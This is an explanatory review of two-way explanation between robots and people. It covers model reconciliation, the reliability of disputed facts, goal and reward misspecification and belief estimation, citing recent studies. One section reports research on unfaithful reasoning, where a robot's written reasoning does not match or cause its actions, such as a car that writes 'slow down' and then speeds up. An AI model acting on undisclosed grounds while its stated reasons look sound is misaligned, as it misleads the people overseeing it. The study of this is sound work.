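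Many errors do no harm, however. If the robot is wrong about a corridor that no competitive route uses, correcting the mistake wouldn't change the plan or the reason for it. The robot's model has to be right about the facts that determine whether the plan works and whether a better one exists. But the robot has to use that same model to identify those facts. For example, if the model wrongly includes a wall across the best route, the robot may conclude that everything beyond the wall is irrelevant.

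### A hundred yes-or-no facts

Suppose a task involves 100 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each passage is open. The robot has 95 of them right and the person has 60 right, and their errors are independent. On average, both are right on 57 facts, only the robot is right on 38, only the person is right on 3, and both are wrong on 2. Each question has only two answers, so they agree when both are wrong. They therefore disagree on 41 facts, and the robot is wrong on 3 of these.

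If the robot tells the person everything it believes and she accepts it all, the number of facts she is right about rises from 60 to 95. This large improvement explains why telling is so attractive when the robot knows more. But telling her everything also adds 3 new errors while removing 38, and the number of facts on which both are wrong rises from 2 to 5. An exchange that settled every dispute correctly would leave both right about 98 facts. It would miss the other two errors because neither party would think to raise them.

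Even a short explanation can contain errors. If the robot sends 3 of the 41 possible corrections, chosen without regard to which are false, the chance that at least one is false is about 21 per cent.

The benefit of an exchange depends on which facts the person is right about. Suppose she is still right about only 60 facts, but these include all 5 that the robot has wrong, perhaps because they concern rooms she has just visited. She and the robot then disagree on 45 facts, and settling every disagreement correctly would leave both right about all 100. But someone who is right about 90 facts and shares all 5 of the robot's errors can't correct any of them. The two would disagree on only 5 facts, and the robot would be right each time.

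| The person | Disputed facts | Robot wrong on | Right after telling | Right if every dispute is settled correctly | Disputes an exchange must settle correctly to beat telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right, independent errors | 41 | 3 | 95 | 98 | more than 93% |
| 60 right, including all 5 robot errors | 45 | 5 | 95 | 100 | more than 89% |
| 90 right, sharing all 5 robot errors | 5 | 0 | 95 | 95 | cannot beat it |

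The last column shows why an exchange can do harm. When the robot only tells, every dispute is settled in its favour, which is correct in 38 of 41 disputes in the independent case. A discussion that settled only 90 per cent of the disputes correctly would leave the pair right about 94 facts, slightly fewer than if the person had just listened. Compromising, or giving way to whoever is more insistent, could do much worse.

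The robot therefore needs to know how reliable the person is about the fact in dispute. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that a passage is open. If someone who is right 60 per cent of the time says the passage is closed, the robot's confidence should fall only to about 93 per cent. If the commander says so while looking at the spot through a drone's camera, and she is right 99 per cent of the time about what she sees, it should fall to about 16 per cent. She may be a better judge of this passage than the robot even if she knows much less about the building as a whole.

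When neither the robot nor the person is clearly better placed to know, the robot can sometimes look again, using their disputes to decide where. In the independent case, checking the 41 disputed facts would find 3 errors, while checking 41 at random would find about 2. In the case where the person is right about all 5 of the robot's errors, checking the 45 disputed facts would find them all.

### Letting both models change

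Moorman and colleagues designed their 2025 framework for teams in which neither side can be sure of having the full picture. The person and the robot each have a set of facts, and each uses them to plan and to predict the other's plan. Write π_R and π_H for the plans that the robot and the person actually follow, and π̂_R and π̂_H for what each party's partner expects it to do. The framework looks for messages in both directions that minimise

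d(π̂_R, π_R) + d(π̂_H, π_H),

where d measures how far a prediction is from the actual plan. Reconciliation is complete when both distances fall below a small threshold.

The person can start an exchange by interrupting aloud, or the robot can start one by asking her why she is not doing what it predicted. A language model then infers from her words whether the robot or the person lacks information, and which facts are missing.

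If the robot lacks a fact, a second language model rewrites the robot's planning model to include it, and the robot tells the person what has changed. If the person lacks a fact, the robot supplies it using a fixed sentence pattern, and the person restates it. Because both kinds of update end with someone stating them in words, either party has a chance to notice that the language model has misunderstood.

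The framework's formal aim is agreement, though, and two parties can agree on something false. If the commander accepts that the imaginary opening is real, she will predict the robot's route correctly and both distances may fall to zero. The triggers have a related weakness, because the robot and commander discuss a false belief only if one of them mentions it or acts on it in a way the other notices, so an error they share may never come up. If the robot has already talked the commander out of a true belief, it has also removed the difference in behaviour that might have prompted a question.

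Moorman and colleagues proposed an experiment with human participants but reported no results. They planned to track how each exchange changed the accuracy of the person's and the robot's models, the agreement between them, and the participants' attitudes to the robot. They would measure accuracy by counting the facts on which the person's final model differed from the true one. In the planned dinner-party tasks, the person, the robot, both or neither could be missing facts, but neither would start with a false belief.

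That is an easier problem than the one in the 100-fact example. If the robot knew 95 facts, the person knew 60, and the rest were blank, they could pool their knowledge and reach about 98 without any disputes. If the other entries were false instead of blank, they would have to settle 41 disputes to reach 98. The proposed experiment would test whether language models can move facts between two sets of knowledge, but not whether they can tell who is right when the two disagree.

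### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A robot can also be wrong, or misleading, about why it acted. When a planner works out a route from M_R, the facts it cites from M_R at least come from the model that produced the plan. Many newer robots instead use a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Some versions first write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*. The network may choose its movements on some other basis, even though this text looks like an explanation.

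An explanation is *faithful* if it gives the actual cause of the action. This is separate from whether it describes the world correctly. A car might stop because it has learned to copy the vehicle in front, while its written reasoning correctly points out a red light. A person watching would see a sensible explanation and sensible driving, but the car might drive through the next red light if it had no vehicle to copy. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) includes correct behaviour for the wrong internal reasons among the ways that a robot's reasoning and actions can fail to match, and warns that it makes failures harder to anticipate.

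Mismatches are easier to see when a robot's movements contradict its words. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm whose written plan was to pick up the soup, but which reached for the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, its written plans were reliably correct, and most failures came from carrying them out. The paper's remedy is to generate several possible movements, simulate each one, and have another model choose the one whose outcome best fits the plan. This improved performance by up to 15 per cent over earlier methods on tasks that combined learned skills in new ways. It also means that the written plan helps determine the action, but the method needs a way to predict each movement's outcome.

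Agreement between a robot's words and its movements is not enough to show that its explanation is faithful. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) give a stricter test, in which someone changes the reasoning and sees whether the action changes to match. If "keep to the lane" is overwritten with "turn right", the car should turn right. This test is hard to build into training, so they instead trained a checker to look for contradictions between the scene, the stated reasons and the car's path. They acknowledge that a car can pass every check and still have chosen its path without using the stated reasons.

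Even by the looser standard, the results were poor. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, a model trained only to imitate annotated examples gave a fully consistent account 28 per cent of the time. Further training to follow human drivers' paths more closely raised this to 43 per cent, and adding the checker raised it to 61 per cent. Another AI model judged the consistency, though it agreed fairly well with human annotators on a sample. In a harder test, Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards to 66 scenes. When a cyclist appeared, one model wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. The model trained with the checker responded properly in both words and movement in 7.6 per cent of scenes, against 4.6 per cent for a leading driving model, Alpamayo 1.5. All the models did badly, and the difference between these two, about five scenes against three, is too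 small to show much.

The stricter test matters for two-way explanation because a person can correct only the reasons she hears. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on two systems, in which another trained model, rather than a person, corrected the robot's written reasoning before the robot acted.

The corrections helped Alpamayo 1.5 on 300 difficult driving clips. They more than doubled the number of statements about braking, and the total drop in speed after such statements nearly tripled. The share of clips with a collision fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. The improvement across all 888 clips was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

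Correcting a robot's statements may achieve little. In the other system, a robot arm controlled by a model called DeepThinkVLA, Karnik and colleagues raised the accuracy of statements about whether the arm was holding something from 69 to 90 per cent, but its success rate over 1,509 attempts barely changed, from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent. Without corrections, when the robot stated an intention to grasp or release something, its gripper moved the right way 9.0 per cent of the time, moved the wrong way 14.9 per cent of the time, and otherwise hardly moved. Some of the cases where it hardly moved may not be errors, since an arm that is still reaching for a cup has no reason to close its gripper yet, but movement in the wrong direction is harder to explain.

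Karnik and colleagues also replaced the arm's reasoning altogether. Over the same 100 tasks, the arm succeeded 86 times with its own reasoning, 89 times with correct reasoning, 90 times with gibberish and 91 times with none. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Changing the text often changed the gripper's commands, but in ways that had no clear relation to what the text meant. If a user told such a robot "But the drawer is actually closed!", it might agree in writing and then act as though the drawer were open.

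The effect of correcting a robot's reasoning may depend on whether the robot writes it before or after deciding. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that written reasoning strongly influences a robot's decision when the robot writes it before acting and bases the action on it. But it also finds that such reasoning can make stronger models perform worse, and it examines designs that move the explanation after the decision. An explanation written after a decision can't have caused it. It may still describe the cause accurately, but a designer would have to establish that separately, and a user who corrected the explanation would have no reason to expect the robot's next action to change.

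### Whether people catch wrong explanations

A person can correct a robot's mistake only if she notices it. In several recent studies, explanations made people more willing to accept a machine's answer without making them much better at telling good answers from bad. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI's predictions when they came with explanations, and that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People's overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

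In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates eight difficult problems each in mathematics, physics or chemistry, along with a language model's answers, half of which were correct. The participants had little chance of checking the answers themselves. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation: the model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

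Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures are a little kinder than that. The percentages of right and wrong answers that people accepted follow from the precision and recall that the study reports:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
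| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Model's reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Compared with the answer alone, one-sided arguments and the model's own reasoning led people to accept right answers much more often and wrong answers slightly more often. The summary barely changed how many wrong answers people accepted, while the arguments for and against lowered the number somewhat. But each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so that reduction amounts to six or seven judgements. The study gives better evidence that people without independent knowledge accept about half of the wrong answers, whatever explanation they receive.

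People do better when they have something to check an explanation against. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants had both evidence and an AI's explanation when they assessed claims. Some reported comparing the two, and one said that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic.

Drivers and passengers can also compare an explanation with what they see on the road. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) tested a self-driving car that drove equally well each time but gave explanations that were accurate, somewhat wrong or very wrong. Average confidence in its driving fell from 5.16 to 3.68 to 2.84 as the errors increased. The participants must have noticed the errors, but they also lost confidence in driving that had not changed. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) measured the same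 attitudes, and people appeared more forgiving of very poor explanations when the driving situation was difficult.

When people can inspect a plan, the plan itself may matter more to them than the planner's explanation of it. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that adding explanations to a language model's plans did not significantly change trust, but the correctness of the plans seemed to affect it. People may also miss errors because they haven't read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) started from the assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail, but found that they had not.

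Unfaithful explanations are harder still to catch, because the person would need to know how the machine decides. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify a series of graphs. Highlighting on each graph showed which part the AI supposedly used, and it overlapped the part it actually used by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Participants were told the AI's answer in 20 practice rounds, then completed 20 rounds without feedback. They predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether small inaccuracies matter.

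Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their success at predicting the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. Some who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI was using. If people judge their own understanding poorly when an explanation is unfaithful, a robot can't detect the problem by asking whether they understood.

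Wrong explanations can also cause lasting errors. Baer and colleagues review an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people learned to classify architectural styles with an AI's help. Those who had received incorrect explanations did worse when they later worked alone. In a similar experiment by Morrison and colleagues on bird identification, incorrect explanations did the most harm to non-experts. Non-experts are also the people a robot most often has something to explain to, and they are the least likely to object when it is wrong.

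A robot can make its errors easier to catch without waiting for a reply. It could tell the commander that the passage looks open, but that it saw the passage only once, in poor light, and the old blueprint shows a wall there. This is still a one-way explanation, like the arguments for and against in the study by Palod and colleagues, and it gives her a reason to check her drone footage before she changes her map. If the footage shows a wall, she can keep her own belief, but the robot will keep heading for the wall unless she can tell it about the wall and her reply changes M_R.

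## What the person knows better: goals and preferences

A robot could have every fact about the collapsed building right and still choose the wrong route, because M_R also contains a goal and costs, which may be wrong. The commander knows what she wants the photograph for, how long she can wait and how much risk to the robot she would accept. If the robot's plan surprises her because she has misunderstood the situation, an explanation corrects the misunderstanding. But the robot may instead be pursuing the wrong goal, and an explanation can then make the error harder to notice.

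### "Why did you not take the short route?"

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a robot that has to drive across a building. The direct route is quicker, but the longer one carries a lower risk of hitting something and disturbs fewer people. Suppose the robot takes the longer route and its user asks why it did not take the direct one.

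She may not know that there are boxes all along the direct route. If so, one sentence about the boxes is enough, since she would have chosen the same detour had she known. Or she may know about the boxes and want the robot to hurry because it is bringing papers for a meeting that has already started. In that case, the sentence about the boxes is true but doesn't answer her objection.

Her question sounds the same in both cases, so the robot has to find out which one it is in. It could say that the short route would have saved five minutes but caused a few more collisions, and ask whether she would still have taken it. "No, I didn't know about the boxes" means she had misunderstood the situation. "Yes, I can live with a few bumps" means the robot has the wrong priorities and should change M_R.

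The robot that Sukkerd and colleagues built gives the first half of that message. It minimises a weighted sum of costs,

C(s, a) = Σ k_i QA_i(s, a),

where each QA_i measures something people care about when the robot takes action a in state s, such as travel time or collisions, and k_i is the weight the robot gives it. To explain its plan, the robot works out an alternative that does better on one measure and says that the gain is not worth the loss on the others. In one example, it rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. If nothing else differs, the robot must count a collision as at least as bad as 12.5 minutes of delay. A user who would put the figure at 10 minutes can now tell that the robot's priorities aren't hers.

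Sukkerd and colleagues ran a user study in which participants judged whether the robot's plan was the best one available for a person with given preferences. They report that the explanations significantly improved both the participants' judgements and their confidence. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) has a similar aim, and shows people pairs of behaviours with the score that a robot's learned objective gives each, so that they can spot a mismatch with their own values. Even when a person spots a wrong priority, the robot keeps it until someone can correct it.

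### How an explanation entrenches the wrong goal

If M_R and est(M_H) differ about the goal, model reconciliation lets the robot correct the person's version to match its own. The correction can be accurate, since M_H is her model of the robot and the robot is pursuing that goal. Once she accepts it, the explanation counts as complete, whether or not she wants that goal pursued, and the robot will take the long way round again tomorrow. If the robot has mentioned only the boxes, she may also conclude that it had no choice.

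*RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) treats one objection as both a possible misunderstanding and a possible preference. Its system helps a fire chief plan the response to a small fire in Tempe, Arizona. The system suggests sending small engines and having the chief address the media. The chief proposes adding big engines and a social media post. The system can explain that the two kinds of engine cannot go out together, and that the media will pick up the news from the post, so the chief needn't address them.

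The system also treats the two additions as evidence of the chief's preferences. It can look for the workable plan that keeps as much of the proposal as possible, show which actions conflict and let the chief choose between them, or offer the largest workable parts of the proposal as options.

RADAR-X explains why a proposal is impossible, but not why it costs too much. Valmeekam and colleagues chose this because the chief may have hidden preferences, and they did not want to rule out a costlier plan that the chief would prefer. A complete explanation would rule it out by showing that the robot's plan is the best under the costs in the robot's own model. But their system assumes that the chief and the planner share a goal, so the chief can reveal a preference about how to put out the fire but cannot tell the planner that it is planning for the wrong fire.

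### Rewards based on a mistaken picture

The robot could instead ask the person to state her objective in full, but what she states will depend on what she expects the robot to do with it. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts from this observation and considers objectives written as a *reward function*, which gives a score for taking an action in a state. The robot looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score, with later scores counting for less.

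In one example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the task ends when the robot reaches either. The supervisor wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it. She rewards the robot for pressing the switch she thinks is safe, so it presses that switch and ends up in the unsafe state.

To define what went wrong, Mechergui and Sreedharan first describe what she wanted as an *expectation set*. Each element has the form ⟨S_e, O, k⟩, where S_e is a set of states, O is a relation such as "equals" or "greater than", and k is a number from 0 to 1. A policy satisfies an element if how often it visits the states in S_e stands in relation O to k. For example, "never enter the unsafe state" means a frequency equal to 0, and "reach the safe state" means a frequency greater than 0. The set can represent many wishes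 about where the robot should and shouldn't go.

A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy the person thinks the robot might choose under it satisfies all her expectations in her model, M_H. A human-sufficient reward function is *misspecified* if at least one policy optimal for it in the robot's model, M_R, violates at least one of those expectations. So she can reason perfectly from her own model and still give the robot a misspecified reward.

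Their first theorem is that sometimes no single reward function works in both models. The supervisor will accept only a reward that favours the switch she believes is safe, and every such reward sends the robot to the unsafe state. So in this case she has no single true reward, which some methods try to infer from the reward a person states.

The switch example works because the reward is for pressing a switch. If the person could reward the robot for arriving in the safe state, the same reward would work in both models. But the theorem doesn't depend on this detail. Suppose she wants the robot to visit both a kitchen and an office. On her map, the robot enters the kitchen first, and a one-way door leads from there to the office. In fact, the robot enters the office first, and the one-way door leads to the kitchen. If the robot earns points for every moment it spends in a room, it will move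 on only when the second room earns it more points. She will therefore assign more points to the office, when the robot needs more points for the kitchen.

If the robot explained the layout, she could write a reward that works, but the robot would still have the old reward until she sent the new one. The robot could instead ask her about outcomes, because "visit both rooms" means the same on either map.

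### Asking about outcomes

Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm for asking such questions when her expectations are only that the robot must visit some states and avoid others. They assume that the robot knows M_H and that she expects it to act optimally. The robot first works out which policies would be optimal for her reward in her model. She can't be counting on the robot to avoid a state that at least one of these policies visits, or to visit a state that at least one of them misses. The remaining candidates are the states that every optimal policy visits, which may be goals, and the states that none visits, which may be forbidden.

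Suppose all the best routes to the photograph on the commander's map go through the north corridor and none uses the stairwell. The corridor goes on the first list and the stairwell on the second, although she may not care about either. Using M_R, the robot looks for a policy that visits everything on the first list and avoids everything on the second. If it finds one, it doesn't need to ask. If rubble blocks the corridor, it finds the policy that departs least from the lists and asks about the departures: "Do I need to visit the north corridor?" and "Do I need to avoid the stairwell?" It updates the lists after each answer and stops when it has a policy that fits them or can show that none exists.

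Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on five kinds of grid world, with up to 144 squares. The robot asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, and even the largest grids took under five minutes. Another method that asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which infers an objective from the stated reward without asking anything, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

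The paper guarantees that its own method violates none. But the calculation as printed requires only that the robot visit each goal state with a frequency of at least zero, which every policy does, so a working version needs a small positive minimum. The comparison with a method that cannot ask questions shows, unsurprisingly, that answers are valuable. It doesn't show that people can supply them, because a program that knew the correct expectations answered every question.

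### The tea and the ladder

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) had earlier studied a simpler version of the problem, in which each action has only one possible outcome and a goal is a list of facts. In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves, at the bottom of the cupboard, are poor, but tea made from them would meet the goal as stated. The user also supplies a plan to fetch a ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

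The robot can't use the plan as instructions, but it can still learn from it about what she wants. It simulates the plan in M_H and finds that, in the final state, there is tea, the tea contains good leaves, and the robot has used a ladder. Her true goal must include the tea and can't include anything outside that final state. If the robot can reach the whole final state another way, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks her about one fact at a time, and in this case learns that she doesn't care about the ladder.

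Asking "Is that all you want?" would not reveal everything the user wants, because she has left out things she cannot imagine going wrong. She would never think to specify that tea should contain water, but she can easily answer if the robot asks whether she would mind tea without water.

The robot needed 4.2 questions on average for the tea task. It needed none in 13 of 25 standard planning problems, but in the others the number was sometimes too high to be practical. One problem about planetary rovers took 29 questions on average, and in the block-stacking problems the robot asked about nearly every fact it could.

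In the later paper, the robot has less information, since the person supplies a reward and no plan, but the paper covers uncertain outcomes and places the robot passes through on the way. In both papers, the robot uses the person's mistaken beliefs to interpret her request but doesn't correct them. For example, a user who wrongly thinks the robot climbs ladders can keep that belief and still get good tea.

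Both papers also assume that the robot knows M_H. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a very small error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the objective inferred from her behaviour. In its experiments, however, the inferred objectives improved steadily as the model of the person improved.

### Telling before asking

People can reveal their goals without stating them. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a person and a robot cooking together when only the person knew the recipe. In one example, she wants soup but the robot expects salad. She waits at a point when someone making salad would add spinach, and the robot infers soup because it assumes she is choosing her actions to inform it. With four possible recipes and a fairly rational simulated person, the pair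 made the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when she acted as if the robot already knew the recipe. However, the simulated person could tell what the robot believed about the recipe, and a real cook may not be able to.

An experiment suggests that explanations can teach a robot a person's goals and preferences. In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) had 135 participants command three robot scouts crossing dangerous ground. Only the scouts could explore the map, but they didn't know how much weight the mission gave to saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. The commander did, so the scouts proposed moves and learned the weights from which proposals the commander accepted or rejected.

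One group saw bare proposals, another also saw a brief reason for each, and a third saw fuller reasons that included the drawbacks. The correlation between the scouts' ranking of the priorities and the true ranking (where 1 is perfect agreement) reached about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. The scouts used the same learning method in all three groups, so explanations must have led people to give more useful replies. The difference between the brief and full versions was not significant, perhaps because people could only accept or reject. Trust did not differ between the groups. Everyone could reply, so the study doesn't compare two-way with one-way explanation. Yuan and colleagues left the effect on team performance to future work.

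A person's stated preference can mislead if they are wrong about what the robot can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long one inland. Someone who wants to arrive safely, but thinks the car drives perfectly, will prefer the cliff road. If designers train a clumsy car on that preference, it may go over the edge.

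Dandekar and colleagues showed people a video of a self-driving car before asking them to choose between faster and more cautious driving. People who had seen it crash chose caution more often than people who had seen it drive well (46 in each group, p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The researchers recommend showing people how the system really behaves before asking what they prefer. They add that the examples have to be representative, or the designers are manipulating the answers.

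To learn whether the commander would accept the risk of using a passage, the robot should first tell her what the risk is. This is the opposite of the order that suits questions of fact, where the robot should ask before it tells.

### When the goal is already settled

In some tasks, the person has nothing to add about the goal. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) notes that planning in the scout game would not be difficult if the scouts already knew the commander's priorities. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) found that learning a person's values during a task improved trust and perceived performance when the robot lacked a good initial estimate of them, so this learning helps less when the robot starts with a good estimate. Designers may also be able to check in advance whether a robot's objective agrees with a person's. *Value Alignment Verification*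 (2020) develops short tests for this, assuming that both objectives are weighted sums of the same features.

A robot doesn't need to ask about a goal that is fixed, explicit and checkable, though the person may still know about a wall that the robot has missed. For example, a courier robot might have to bring a numbered parcel to a numbered room by noon, under written rules that cover everything the recipient could object to. If its route surprises her, it isn't because they disagree about the goal, and the robot may only need to tell her that a lift is closed.

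All three conditions matter. The request for tea was fixed and easy to check, but it left out the quality of the leaves. The commander can check that a photograph shows the right spot, but that doesn't settle how many minutes of delay a safer route is worth. Even then, the robot can sometimes do without an answer. In the 13 planning problems that needed no questions, it did not know the user's full goal, but it found a plan that achieved everything she could have meant, so her reply would not have changed the plan.

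## How a robot estimates what the person believes, and how good the estimates are

Most of the methods described so far start from est(M_H), the robot's estimate of the model the person uses to judge its plan, and assume that the estimate is accurate. A real robot has to build this estimate from what it can observe, such as the reports the person has received, how she moves and what questions she asks.

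### Why watching the person is not enough

Sreedharan and colleagues note in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that people's past behaviour is evidence of how they see their own task, whereas M_H is about the robot. If the commander has walked through part of the building herself and kept away from one corridor, she probably thinks it is blocked. The robot could add that to est(M_H), but her model of her own task and her model of the robot would be the same only if she assumed that the robot was just like her.

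Some of the beliefs that guide a person's own actions also shape what she expects of the robot. Rubble that blocks a person often blocks a robot too, so a commander who avoids a corridor will probably expect the robot to avoid it. But the way she walks doesn't show whether she thinks the Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm before it drives.

Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* that a user may also be unable to demonstrate M_H by giving examples of what she expects the robot to do, though she can say which of its moves surprise her. They add that a program that learned a model of her expectations might describe the task in terms she doesn't use.

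### Keeping a record of what she has seen and heard

In the collapsed building, the robot can start by setting est(M_H) to the blueprint it shares with the commander, then update the estimate whenever she receives a report or looks through a camera. This record can include beliefs that never show in her behaviour.

The record has to include more than the content of each message. Gurney and Marsella (2026) argue in *The Theory of Mind Utility* that to work out what someone believes, you have to reconstruct what she encountered, in what order, from whom and how credible it was. In their example, Sam reads "chocolate" on the label of a bag of popcorn that she can't see into, so she believes it contains chocolate. But if a friend she trusts has already told her to ignore the label because the bag contains popcorn, she believes the friend. Some language models have failed this second version by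 relying on the label. Similarly, suppose a firefighter whom a commander trusts tells her that a passage is closed, and the robot later tells her it is open. If the robot stored only the latest message, it would make the same mistake and assume she believes the passage is open.

Gurney and Marsella describe the inference as a search through possible accounts of what the person knows. Each account gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it explains her behaviour, and the search stops once overall confidence is high enough. The version they implemented calculates confidence after ℓ accounts as

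C_ℓ = 1 − (1 − f_1)(1 − f_2)…(1 − f_ℓ),

where f_j is the score of account j. Suppose the commander sends a second team the long way round. She may believe that the short passage is closed, or that it is open but unsafe. If each account scores 0.8, confidence reaches 0.96, although the two accounts disagree about whether the passage is open. As Gurney and Marsella explain, high confidence means only that the behaviour makes sense, so a robot shouldn't treat 0.96 as the probability that est(M_H) is right. The program they supply shows that their definitions fit together, but not how often the method identifies real people's beliefs.

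Any record has gaps. The commander may, for example, have been on the phone when the robot's report arrived.

A robot with no record can start from a guess about a typical user. Sreedharan and colleagues consider having the robot assume that the user lacks certain facts, or even that she knows nothing about the task and so thinks every plan is possible. If she asks why the robot didn't take an impossible route, it can give her the facts that rule that route out. The answer still works if she knows more than the robot assumed. But if she has false beliefs as well as gaps in her knowledge, she may still doubt that the robot's own plan will work.

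### Inferring beliefs from actions

A person's behaviour is more useful as evidence of her beliefs when the robot is meant to help her do her task better, because the robot then needs to know how she understands that task. In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes designed a robot coach that works this way. The coach treats the person's reward function as a set of components and tracks how likely she is to know each one. If it predicts that she will fail because she doesn't know a component, it tells her about it.

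Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a visitor knows about a fire in the central hallway. People who know about it would enter the hallway 5 per cent of the time, and people who don't would enter it 80 per cent. If she heads for the hallway, the probability that she doesn't know rises from 50 to 94 per cent. But if her nearest exit is in the other direction, she will walk away from the hallway whether or not she knows, and the robot learns nothing. This is harmless for coaching, since she doesn't need the warning. It is a problem if the robot is about to detour round the fire itself and must decide whether to explain why.

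*One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) applies the idea to evacuating a building. Its system, SPEAR, infers a person's reward function from which parts of the building she has covered and which exit she is heading for. It then simulates the route she will take under that reward function, finds the hazards on it, and looks for the most economical set of phrases that describes them.

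SPEAR's inference assumes that the person plans rationally, that she is right about what her actions will do, and that her mistakes come from a wrong reward function. A visitor who knows about the fire but thinks the other door is locked might behave exactly like one who hasn't heard about the fire, and SPEAR would then tell the first visitor something she already knows. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* describes an earlier method, by Reddy and colleagues, that instead assumes people's reward function matches the robot's and infers what they believe about the effects of actions. Each method has to assume that one part of the person's model is correct to infer the other, because an error in either part can lead to the same behaviour.

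Tabrez and colleagues report that SPEAR runs much faster and handles much larger problems than earlier work. For the original coach, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reports that participants rated the robot's helpfulness, sociability and intelligence. None of these measures shows how often the robot correctly identified the gap in a person's knowledge.

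### Learning from earlier users

Sreedharan and colleagues' 2019 method predicts whether each step of the robot's behaviour will make sense to the person, and how each possible message would change that, without reconstructing her beliefs.

In their example, a warehouse robot carries boxes from racks to a dispatch chute. A new employee sees it interrupt a delivery to visit a spot on the floor. The robot recharges there, and it must also take fragile boxes there for inspection. Asking the employee which step puzzles her wouldn't necessarily reveal what she doesn't know. If the robot says it can recharge there, but she thinks its battery is full, she will still be puzzled.

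The method therefore learns from other people. Earlier users watch the robot, receive a random selection of messages about its task, and mark each step as understandable or not. From these marks, a program learns a *labelling function*, L(⟨s, a, s′⟩, m). Its inputs are a step, in which action a takes the robot from state s to state s′, and a set of messages m. Its output is 1 if a person who has received those messages will find the step understandable, and 0 otherwise. To explain a series of steps, the robot chooses the messages that minimise

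C(m) + α Σ_i (1 − L(⟨s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}⟩, m)).

C(m) is the cost of the messages, the sum counts the steps that remain puzzling, and α is the weight given to each one. If a message costs 1 and α is 0.5, the robot will leave a single puzzling step unexplained but will send a message that explains three.

The method assumes that earlier users resemble the new one, that the order of the messages doesn't matter, and that people judge each step from the current state alone. Sreedharan and colleagues tested it in simulations on three small grid worlds, creating each simulated user by changing three randomly chosen parameters of the robot's model. A decision tree, one of the simplest kinds of learned model, predicted these users' labels well after at most 900 examples.

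They then tested whether real people's reactions were consistent enough to learn from. They recruited 45 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave them the same basic facts about the warehouse. Each worker watched eight runs in which a robot with a full battery carried a fragile box. After the first run, the workers began receiving the seven possible messages in random order. The researchers discarded data from seven people who had found nothing puzzling in the first run. For the other 38, the decision tree scored an average of 0.935 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest.

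The tree also predicted that one message, saying that fragile boxes need inspection at the station, would explain the visit there. People could work out that this box must be fragile. The message was shorter than the minimally complete explanation, which assumes that the person infers nothing about the robot's model beyond what she hears.

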